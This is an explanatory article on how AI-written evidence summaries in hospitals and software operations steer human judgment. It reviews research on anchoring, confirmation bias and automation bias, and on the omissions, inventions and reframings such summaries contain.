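# How AI-written evidence summaries steer human diagnosis and root-cause judgments

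## What are AI-written evidence summaries, and how do people reason from them?

An evidence summary is a short account of what a larger body of records shows, written for someone who has to make a decision. People have long written them as nurses' handovers, referral letters and engineers' notes after a night on call. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and produce text, now write many of them too. An LLM can summarize a patient's chart, a service's logs or the record of another AI system's work in a paragraph or a page, often within a minute. The reviewer is the person who reads the summary and is responsible for the resulting diagnosis, root-cause judgment or approval.

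In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after three days of worsening breathlessness. Her record contains several hundred documents, and the AI summary begins with her heart failure: a four-year history, two hospital admissions, swollen ankles at her last clinic visit, and a raised blood marker of heart strain this morning. All of this is true, but the summary leaves out a physiotherapist's note from last week that mentions a recent knee replacement and one calf thicker than the other. The woman has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, which can raise the same blood marker.

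In another example, an online shop's checkout starts to fail at 14:10. The on-call engineer gets an AI brief that leads with the release of a new version of the checkout software, which finished at 13:58. That is also true, but at 14:05 another team started a reporting job that used up every connection the shop's database allows. The brief does not mention that servers still running the old version are failing too.

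Every statement in the two accounts is true, and both open with a plausible idea. When someone with heart failure is breathless, heart failure is often the cause. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the discipline of keeping large software services running), recommends asking what touched a system last. A working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, such as a configuration change or a shift in load. Many experienced reviewers would have started with the same ideas on their own.

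### Three grades of account

AI accounts differ in how much of the reasoning they have already done by the time the reviewer sees them.

| Grade | Breathless patient | Outage | Work left to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects evidence | Heart failure for four years; ankles swollen; heart marker raised today | Deployment finished 13:58; errors from 14:10 | Check the facts, and find out what else the record holds |
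| Interprets evidence | Fluid is building up despite treatment | The errors follow the deployment and affect the part it changed | Also judge whether the facts support that link |
| Names a conclusion | Probable acute heart failure | Probable cause: the 13:58 deployment | Also compare it with rival explanations, including unlisted ones |

The work of checking an output increases quickly towards the bottom of the table. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts software that flags a spot on a scan, which a doctor can inspect with little effort, with software that states a diagnosis in fluent prose. Checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it alone. Sánchez hypothesises that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis.

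When a summary only selects facts from the record, the facts it includes can be easy to check. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a chart-search and summary tool at Duke University's health system, in which every claim carries a citation that opens the source passage. With a tool like that, the emergency doctor could confirm the heart failure in seconds. But no citation would lead to the physiotherapist's note, because the summary includes nothing from it. To find what a summary left out, the doctor has to go back to the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

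*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's tools for outages, which cover the whole range. "AI Alert" takes about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, with links to the source data. "Investigation Dashboards" assess which anomalies are related to the alert and worth examining. "Incident Hypothesis" gives the engineer one likely cause and steps to verify it. Even these categories overlap, since AI Alert may also suggest possible causes.

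The line between selecting evidence and interpreting it is loose in hospitals too. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but its users decide what to ask of it. Of the 80,465 requests that Yeh and colleagues sorted, 40.4% were for a summary or synthesis, 15.9% for retrieval of something in the chart, and 14.7% for an evaluation or a derived result. A model can also interpret when its task is only to select. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and one AI summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the patient had simply tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. While testing a discharge-summary task, Duke's clinicians found that the model sometimes added up doses incorrectly when they were described in prose. They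 had it copy medication text word for word and forbade the arithmetic, which in effect moved the task from interpretation back to selection.

### How diagnosis proceeds

Doctors and engineers both describe their reasoning as hypothetico-deductive. They propose a cause, work out what else should be true if it is right, and check. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, trace the medical version to studies in the 1970s, in which physicians thought aloud while they examined people trained to play patients. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early on and then gathered information to confirm or refute them. Medical students used the same method, but the experts had better hypotheses. A tool that supplies the first hypothesis therefore affects the step where expertise seems to lie.

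The National Academies' *The Diagnostic Process* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. The clinician gathers information, interprets it and forms a working diagnosis, which may be a single disease or a list of diseases that could explain the findings (a differential diagnosis). New information narrows the list. Once one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate accounts for all the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's circumstances, and whether one disease is enough to explain the case. Throughout, the clinician judges whether there is enough information. Clinicians can stop when they have reduced their doubt enough to choose the next step well, even if they are not certain of the diagnosis.

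Some findings do much more of this narrowing than others. *Transforming clinical reasoning* likens the cycle to Bayes' rule, with the caveat that clinicians rarely calculate anything. The rule takes the odds between two explanations before a finding and multiplies them by how much more often that finding occurs under one explanation than under the other:

odds after = odds before × (frequency under explanation A ÷ frequency under explanation B)

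Suppose, with invented numbers, that heart failure starts out four times as likely as a clot. The raised blood marker appears in 90% of such patients with heart failure and 60% of those with a clot, so the odds become 4 × 90/60, or six to one for heart failure. One calf is thicker than the other in 5% of the heart failure patients and 40% of those with a clot. If the two findings are independent, the odds become 6 × 5/40, or 0.75 to one, and a clot is now more likely. A doctor whose summary mentions the marker but omits the calf stops at six to one. Unlike the biases below, a one-sided selection can mislead even a rational reader who doesn't allow for what it may have left out.

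In the outage, the state of the old servers helps distinguish between the explanations. If they fail too, the new version can hardly be the whole explanation. Engineers can also change something in a controlled way and watch what happens, which Google calls treating the system. Rolling back the deployment is both a test and a possible fix, and it may take only minutes. A patient's response to a drug also informs the diagnosis, but a woman with a clot who spends the evening on diuretics (drugs that drain excess fluid) has lost hours. Google also tells engineers to get the service working before they start root-cause analysis, the work of establishing why a failure happened. The postmortem, a written review that explains the incident and draws lessons from it, can also wait. Even then there may be no single root cause, because several factors that are harmless alone can produce a failure together.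 ACM Queue (2020) reported from research on Google's own engineers that practice often departs from this approach under the pressure of a live incident.

In one of Google's worked examples, a team used this loop to reject a wrong theory and find out why an application had slowed nearly tenfold. A developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one kind of database call, which often indicates a missing index, so the team checked for one. They dropped the theory when they found that images, which did not come from that database, were also loading slowly. The cause was an automated security scan that, through an old bug, had created thousands of access-list entries, all of which the application checked on every request. The team had earlier noticed a small rise in database writes just before the slowdown but dismissed it as coincidence, and a short account written that day could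 reasonably have left it out.

### Where a summary enters the reasoning

A summary can affect which hypotheses come to mind. In Schmidt and Mamede's account, findings activate diseases in a physician's memory, and the activated disease then directs the search, so the order of the findings can influence which diseases the physician considers. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal JAMA that a summary's length, organisation and tone could each influence a clinician's interpretation. In an example from their article, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), a radiography report mentioned chills and a cough, and its summary added "fever", which completed a recognisable picture of disease.

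*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first answer or value one was given. The emergency doctor anchors if she later hears about the calf and still treats a clot as a remote possibility. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, point out that the anchor in a diagnosis has typically been the clinician's own first impression. A ready-made AI narrative supplies an anchor before the clinician has begun. They suspect, though it is still to be tested, that this changes the clinician's job from generating possible diagnoses to checking one. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, note that a doctor who types a case into a chatbot must first decide what matters in it, whereas a tool inside the health record can deliver its output without that step.

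A summary can also affect which records the reviewer opens. The doctor, thinking of heart failure, opens the old heart scans and cardiology letters. The engineer opens the list of code changes in the deployment, and in any large release something will look suspicious. Both find real evidence, but most of it would be there whichever explanation were true. This is *confirmation bias*, seeking or weighing evidence so that it favours the hypothesis one already holds.

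*Premature closure* means settling on an explanation before testing the plausible alternatives. A doctor can reasonably give a diuretic on a provisional diagnosis, and an engineer can roll back a suspect release, while still looking for other causes. They close prematurely if the doctor cancels the scan that would have shown the clot, or the engineer files the incident under "bad deployment" and stops investigating. Hunton and colleagues worry that confident prose encourages this, because it can make a clinician feel that a question has been answered when the uncertainty is unchanged.

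### Relying on the account

Those three errors are older than computers, but *automation bias* is specific to automated sources. A person relies on automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence themselves. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into the usual two types. A *commission error* is following wrong automated advice, as when the doctor treats heart failure because the account named it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not mention it, as when she never learns about the calf. One account can cause both errors in the same patient's care. An omission error does not require any advice, so a summary that only selects evidence can still cause one.

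Distrusting every AI summary would cause errors of its own. If the woman's heart had really been failing, a doctor who ignored the summary would have wasted time she needed. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and people fail at both. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested chart summaries, not AI diagnoses, and physicians' comments suggested that some had disregarded the summaries entirely after noticing what they took for minor inaccuracies. Sánchez describes a better-calibrated habit: form hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one item of evidence, and investigate any disagreement.

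*Rubber-stamping* is approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the output was correct. A single case cannot reveal it, because an engineer who accepts a correct brief after checking the old servers leaves the same click in the log as one who accepts it unread. Only a wrong brief would show the difference. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this problem in the review of AI-written code, where they say that reading four to ten times the present volume line by line leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping.

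### Where these accounts are in use, and what they are good for

By early 2026, clinicians were using the chart-summary feature in Epic's health-record software more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. In July 2026, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts in its Epic system. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes how staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London assessed AI summaries of patients' records in live use. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) refers to a growing number of institutions where clinicians can ask questions about a patient's record. In software operations, AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, investigate outages and brief the engineers. Some also summarise their own activity. For example, when Google's "AI Operator"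 cannot find a cause, it hands the incident to a person with a summary of everything it has tried.

The case for these summaries is strong because relevant facts about one patient are scattered across progress notes, discharge letters, orders and test results. According to *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data* (Otto, 2026), many doctors are trying to work out before a visit why the patient is seeing them at all. Nobody can read several hundred documents in the ten minutes available. Without the AI summary, the doctor in the invented case would probably have opened the most recent discharge letter, found heart failure in its first line, and never reached the physiotherapist's note. It is therefore fair to compare the AI's selection with that of a hurried human. Summaries written by colleagues have gaps too. In the comparison on simulated records, raters scored the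 AI version above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and one of those clinician-written summaries had a significant omission.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, twenty clinicians and clinical staff each worked through ten charts, five with Scout and five with the health record alone, in random order. Cases took an average of 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 minutes without it. Senior physicians who did not know which outputs came from Scout rated those outputs no worse than the others for accuracy, completeness or relevance, within a margin of half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The trial tested evidence summaries, but participants used them to complete set tasks from the chart, with instructions to verify their work, and not to diagnose an unexplained illness. In a later survey of 100 Scout users by Yeh and colleagues, some said the tool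 had found information they had missed in their own reading. Physicians in the *Verifiable Summarization* study, however, were not significantly faster with summaries, though all said they were likely to use such a tool.

Google compared incidents with and without the Incident Hypothesis and found that engineers restored service 10% sooner on average with it. The comparison tested a named cause rather than a summary alone, and faster recovery does not establish that the named cause was right. Hospital research also tends to focus on speed and effort. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a 90-day randomised trial, uses physicians' ratings of their own task load as its primary outcome. Its exploratory outcomes include time, usability and patient experience.

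## What did earlier research find about anchoring and automation bias?

A short summary can save a reviewer time but also steer the diagnosis. Researchers looked for this effect in nurses' notes, written practice cases and cockpit warnings long before language models existed. None of these studies tested an AI evidence summary, and the closest match is a line a nurse types before the doctor sees the patient.

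### The triage note

In US Veterans Affairs (VA) emergency departments, triage nurses record a "Patient Visit Reason" for each patient. For a breathless patient with a history of heart failure, the nurse may write "SOB" (shortness of breath) or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined whether mentioning heart failure affected the search for a pulmonary embolism, the same clot as in the invented case of the breathless woman. They studied 108,019 visits to 104 VA facilities between 2011 and 2018. Every patient already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so the mention added little to what was in the chart. Nurses mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of the visits.

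The analysis compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for age, heart rate, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, the severity of the heart failure and other differences.

| Adjusted outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any test for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for heart strain | 78.0% | 71.1% |
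| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Clots were about equally common in the two groups, but doctors found them later when the note mentioned heart failure. They found two of 43 clots (5%) during the emergency visit when the note mentioned it, compared with 231 of 1,081 (21%) when it didn't. This comparison depends on Ly and colleagues' assumption that the clots were already present at the visit, and the 5% is based on two patients.

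Nurses did not add the letters at random. The patients they labelled had been hospitalised with heart failure more often in the previous year, and fewer of them had a racing heart, which can be a sign of a clot, so a doctor might reasonably test them less. Ly and colleagues answer that the label did not predict who had a clot. That is a good answer but not a conclusive one, because the confidence interval includes the possibility that clots were about a fifth rarer in the labelled group. Testing fell by more than that, by a third. Some clots may also have gone unrecorded because nobody looked for them.

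The doctors may have been reacting to what the patient told them instead of the nurse's note. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same, and the study could not separate the two influences. It also could not show whether the delays harmed anyone. The patients were 97.5% men, and their average age was 72. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

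A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that such experiments would be useful and that earlier anchoring studies had focused on numbers. For example, in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 medical providers and trainees scenarios that included a value from a prior assessment. The participants' estimates stayed too close to that value, and the bias did not vary significantly with level of training.

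### Distracting findings

Sílvia Mamede's group in Rotterdam had already come close to the missing experiment, using a misleading finding instead of a misleading label. They call this a *salient distracting feature*, meaning a finding that is unrelated to the patient's present problem but strongly suggests a disease that seems plausible at first. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a patient with an overactive thyroid who complains of muscle weakness and has also taken a statin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle. The doctor notices the statin, thinks of statin-related muscle disease and stops looking for other causes.

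In that study, 34 residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed four cases quickly and another four after listing the findings for and against each candidate disease. Errors attributed to distracting features fell from 29 of the 136 quick diagnoses to 16 of the 136 reflective ones, while correct diagnoses rose from 58 to 71. The total number of other errors hardly changed. Fourth-year medical students gained nothing from the same exercise. Senior doctors identified the distracting features only after the fact, so the study could not establish that those features had caused the errors.

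The group then planted the features on purpose. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 residents diagnosed cases with no distracting feature, one at the beginning, or one at the end. They diagnosed complex cases correctly 43% of the time without the feature, 36% with it at the end and 18% with it at the beginning. Only the early position had a reliable effect. The residents also had the contrary evidence in front of them, in a short text. Case texts rarely exceeded 300 words, according to *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, which draws on five experiments of this type.

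In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) tested how well 68 residents knew the findings that distinguish six diseases from their lookalikes. A week later, the residents diagnosed cases of those diseases. They slowed down and felt less confident when a case contained a distracting feature. Residents with more knowledge slowed down as much as those with less, but were misled less often. Slowing down did not make up for not knowing which findings to look for. Sánchez draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, in which gaps in knowledge and cognitive biases contribute about equally to diagnostic failure, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

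A finding can also mislead just by being typical of a disease. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) added findings to written cases. These findings fitted a disease well but did not help to distinguish it from the alternatives. Under Bayes' rule, such findings should not change the odds of the disease, but adding them almost tripled the odds that the 55 residents would diagnose it. A summary padded with true, typical and uninformative findings could have the same effect.

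### How a label hardens

A diagnosis can come to seem more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next, which clinicians call *diagnostic momentum*. For example, a paramedic writes "possible heart failure", the triage nurse shortens it to "heart failure", and the ward doctor writes "known heart failure, now worse", although nobody has done another test. Someone who later finds the same diagnosis in three notes can also mistake one guess for three independent opinions.

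Deference helps a diagnostic label pass from one clinician to the next. Monash University's *The idioms guide to cognitive bias in diagnosis* gives the example of a doctor who worries about a patient's pain and difficult breathing after neck surgery. The surgeon says by telephone that such symptoms are to be expected. The doctor accepts this and misses an expanding haematoma, a collection of blood. In UCLA Health's *"Anchoring bias" can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians for deadly conditions*, Ly similarly urges medical teams "not to anchor their colleagues when relaying information".

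Evidence for diagnostic momentum comes mostly from teaching cases like the neck surgery one, and the VA study covered only one handover. An AI summary could plausibly make the problem worse. If nine notes all copied the paramedic's guess, a summary of them may present that guess as a well-documented diagnosis.

### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Many of these studies attribute their results to anchoring. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that experiments with written cases (vignettes) often cannot support that label. They respond to a Spanish experiment in which a patient's own suggestion of a serious disease influenced physicians' diagnoses, and they accept the result but not the explanation. In the psychologists' original sense, even a random number can be an anchor and pull an estimate towards it.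 A patient who names a disease gives the doctor a hypothesis, and the doctor may then look for evidence to support it, which would be confirmation bias. Both biases lead to the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone cannot show which one influenced the doctor.

Their proposed experiment independently varies the type of cue doctors get and when they write down their own hypotheses. Some doctors get a meaningless cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others get a meaningful one, such as a disease that the patient suggests. Half of each group write their hypotheses before the cue and half afterwards. A further group gets no cue. If the meaningless cue shifts diagnoses, that is pure anchoring. If the meaningful cue has a different effect once doctors have committed to their own ideas, it is probably acting through the hypotheses they hold. The experimenters would also record which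 questions doctors ask and which tests they order, because requesting only evidence that could support the suggested disease is direct evidence of confirmation bias.

By that last criterion, the VA doctors' behavior seems to fit confirmation bias at least as well as anchoring. When the note mentioned heart failure, they ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for a clot. But test orders alone cannot establish confirmation bias, because a doctor who considered heart failure more likely and searched without bias would order much the same tests.

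Martínez and Martínez suggest that delaying the decision or using a different starting point may be enough to counter anchoring, whereas confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. Anchors can also be useful, for instance when a doctor starts from the true frequency of a disease. They consider it an open question whether the diagnoses that record systems display on screen act as anchors or as hypotheses. The same question applies to an AI summary that opens with "four-year history of heart failure".

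### Automation bias in the flight simulator

Research on how people use machine advice began separately, largely in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier, Mark Burdick and their colleagues coined the term automation bias for errors they saw among people using automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a NASA project, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

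The experimenters told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. Over 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

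These students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and their estimate for its instructions was too low by a similar amount. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid got right and lost about six on the twelve that it got wrong. If people kept responding the same way, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, which would be a poor assumption in an emergency department, where one missed clot can outweigh many small gains.

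In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding a partner made no difference to omission or commission errors. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directives made no difference either, nor did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. When the experimenters explained both types of error in advance, commission errors fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but omission errors did not fall.

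Skitka also wanted to know whether people overlooked the gauges or saw them and preferred the computer. Seventy students read a scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. They also learned how reliable each source was. On average, they followed the more reliable source and showed no preference for the computer. A scenario about a car gave the same result. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges before acting. That is plausible, but people in the simulator also had to steer, while the students reading the scenarios had nothing else to attend to.

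Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that professional airline pilots were also prone to the bias, and that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots later remembered expected warning signs that had not been there. An engineer reconstructing an outage from memory with an AI account at hand might make the same mistake.

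In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed attention as the mechanism behind both complacency and automation bias. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention away from the one the automation seems to be handling. This is often sensible because a reliable aid seldom needs watching, but when the aid fails, the only sign may be in readings the person has stopped checking. Their account also covers people who look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, which Skitka's explanation does not. For example, a doctor thinking about heart failure could read the physiotherapist's note without registering the swollen calf.

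### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Next to each image, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen the ratings and made some of them wrong. The wrong ratings sharply reduced accuracy at all three levels of experience, though least among the very experienced radiologists. The experiment tested AI recommendations without evidence summaries.

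The simulated system was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The results therefore show what happens when a suggestion is wrong, but are little help in estimating how much harm a real product would do. Sánchez, who appraised the experiment, treats findings from simulated reading studies as signals that need confirmation. The same review covers a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that used a working AI system. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. AI support can improve average performance and still cause errors when it is wrong, as the aid did in the simulator.

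### From short signals to fluent accounts

If these results carry over to AI summaries, the opening lines should matter most in difficult cases. A summary that begins with heart failure should make doctors less likely to look for a clot, even if it mentions the calf further down. A summary could have this effect without naming a diagnosis, because one true but irrelevant finding was enough in Mamede's experiments. Incident responders describe a similar fixation on an early theory.

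Omission errors should be more common with summaries than in the simulator. Students there could check a gauge by moving their eyes, and they still missed about four in ten of the unannounced events. The emergency doctor would have to search several hundred documents. Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts that she will search less when she is busy and when the tool has been reliable, so she may check a very good summary tool least, even when it has left something out. A reminder to verify the summary would probably help little. Placing the conflicting evidence beside the claim looks more promising, but only works if the system has detected the conflict.

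It is harder to predict who would be most at risk. Training level made no significant difference in the study by Liaw and colleagues. Long experience partly protected Dratsch's radiologists, and knowledge of the specific diseases helped Mamede's residents. A lung specialist might well notice that a breathless patient's summary has no information about her legs, while an equally senior doctor from another field might not.

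The signals in these studies were only a few letters, an instruction to press a button or a rating, with no reasons given. A fluent account can connect facts into a story and explain away an awkward finding, but it might also help the reader by expressing doubt, linking to its sources or setting out rival explanations. Later trials with language models include fluent reasoning, though mostly in support of a diagnosis.

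The people in the experiments could also see the evidence for themselves, as a complete 300-word case, a panel of gauges or the mammogram. The simulator's aid was either right or wrong about each event, and the students knew there was a gauge to check. The emergency doctor's summary is accurate but does not hint at the physiotherapist's note.

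## What do AI summaries leave out, add or reframe?

An AI summary gives readers evidence that a model has already selected and reworded. The model can leave out or add information, change how severe or certain a finding sounds, or change the order and emphasis. The table shows how each distortion could look in the two invented cases.

| Distortion | Breathless patient | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the knee replacement or the thicker calf | Nothing about the 14:05 reporting job |
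| Invention | "No recent surgery", which is in none of the notes | "No other changes in the past hour", though the model saw only one team's changes |
| Changed severity or certainty | A paramedic's "possible heart failure" becomes "known acute heart failure" | An engineer's "maybe the new version?" becomes "caused by the new version" |
| Changed order or emphasis | The calf comes last, after nine lines about her heart | The failing old servers come last, after a long list of code changes |

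A reader could catch the invented and altered statements by comparing them with the record. That check can miss an omission or a change of emphasis, because every sentence in the summary may be accurate.

### Omissions

In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tested a summary tool in their Epic record system before the hospital deployed it. They ran it on recent patients' charts and wrote comments on the summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) sorted the comments on 147 summaries by type. Praise was the most common, with 71 instances. The physicians reported missing information 46 times, confusing passages 20 times, and invented or wrong information five times.

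The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was already old by the time of the study. It could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), including its own output, and 27 comments concerned technical limits of this kind. One physician got a summary of only two notes. Newer models can process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so this cause of omissions matters much less now. But the tool also left out facts from the notes it was given. For example, one summary omitted that the patient was undergoing tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes being summarised.

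Kahl and colleagues counted physicians' comments rather than measuring an error rate. The physicians could report only the gaps they noticed, and omissions are the hardest distortion to notice from the summary alone, because they leave no statement for a doctor to doubt and look up. If the breathless woman's summary contains nothing about her calves, the doctor cannot tell whether somebody examined them and found them normal, nobody examined them, or the model left out the note. Occasionally a gap is noticeable from the surrounding text, as when one physician at UC San Diego wondered why a summary jumped from migraines to a routine women's health examination.

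Every summary leaves out most of its source, so whether an omission is an error depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. The physiotherapist's note would be irrelevant if the woman had come about a rash. The UC San Diego tool used one fixed prompt for everyone, although emergency physicians and family doctors need different information from a chart. One physician reading about a patient's colonoscopy got a list that included bunions, chickenpox and infertility.

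People also omit information when they summarise, but Kahl and colleagues had no human-written summaries for comparison. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* did. Seven family doctors wrote 70 simulated records of ten consultations each. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions with the record at hand. The AI summaries omitted important information less often than the doctors' summaries. The raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors' summaries.

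The two studies are compatible. The simulated records were short enough for GPT-4 to read in full, while the UC San Diego tool often had only part of the real charts it summarized. Omissions can also be the most common fault in AI summaries even if hurried people leave out more. The comparison between AI and human summaries is weaker because the raters correctly guessed who had written each one about 90% of the time, though they were not supposed to know.

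The doctors' summaries still got the higher overall score, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. They were also more selective, and raters agreed that they were free of superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4's summaries. Superfluous information may distort readers' judgment as well as waste their time, since typical but uninformative findings swayed the residents whom Phang and colleagues tested.

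### Inventions and changes of severity

AI scribes, which are closely related to chart summary tools, turn the audio of a consultation into a clinical note. A summary tool may later process that note as part of the record. Between August 2024 and January 2025, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran recordings of eight acted consultations through seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with verified transcripts. Every product made errors, and four doctors rated how serious each error was.

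| Type of error | Share of all errors | Serious errors within that type |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of a clinical detail from the consultation | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Statement that contradicts the recording | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Invention with no basis in the recording | 7.8% | 18.8% |

An invention was more than three times as likely to be serious as an omission, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the serious errors. Each product wrote notes of about the same length whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven, which suggests that the scribes wrote to a fixed length rather than for complete coverage.

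One scribe recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker, an error the patient could at least correct. Draper and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous invention, in which a note records "no chest pain" although nobody discussed it. An invented negative can be worse than an omission. The emergency doctor may still ask about surgery if the note doesn't mention it. But if she reads "no recent surgery", she seems to have her answer already, and under Bayes' rule it lowers the odds of a clot when the true answer would have raised them.

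Four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis that the clinician had not mentioned. Each did so once, in the consultation about prostate symptoms, and the diagnosis was usually benign prostatic hyperplasia, a non-cancerous enlargement of the gland. This is a reasonable guess, but the next doctor to open the record would take it for a colleague's opinion, and a later AI summary could present it as one.

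The scribes did worst in the consultation about a rash, where the clinician was unsure and wanted more tests. The median note had five errors, compared with none in the headache consultation, where the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan. Draper and colleagues suggest that uncertainty, hesitant speech or ambiguous phrasing may explain the difference, but they could not separate these explanations with only one consultation of each kind.

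Changing a word can matter as much as adding one. The clearest example from UC San Diego concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Kahl and colleagues write that the AI summary substituted "severe" for "moderate". But according to the physician's own comment, which they reproduce in a table, the cardiologist had noted severe stenosis and the summary contained "moderate". The comment is probably more reliable because it is closer to the event.

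Whether a summary exaggerates or understates the severity of a stenosis can affect how easily doctors catch the mistake. Severe stenosis often leads to a discussion about replacing the valve, while doctors may simply monitor moderate stenosis. An exaggerated grade would therefore probably prompt somebody to check the latest heart scan and find the mistake. An understated grade gives them less reason to check, so it may be nearly as hard to notice as an omission.

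### Order, emphasis and tone

Emphasis is harder to score, because a summary can be accurate and still leave a different impression from its source. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured it in Amazon reviews of electronics and in news interviews. They describe the method in an earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. A pair with two different labels counted as a framing change:

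framing-change rate = pairs with different labels ÷ all pairs

The published average across the tested models was 26.42%. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, none of which was a leading model even in 2025. Rates ranged from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3-4B on interviews. Outright reversals were rare. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarised reviews, it changed 7.4% of them from positive to neutral, but only 1.4% from negative to positive and 0.2% from positive to negative.

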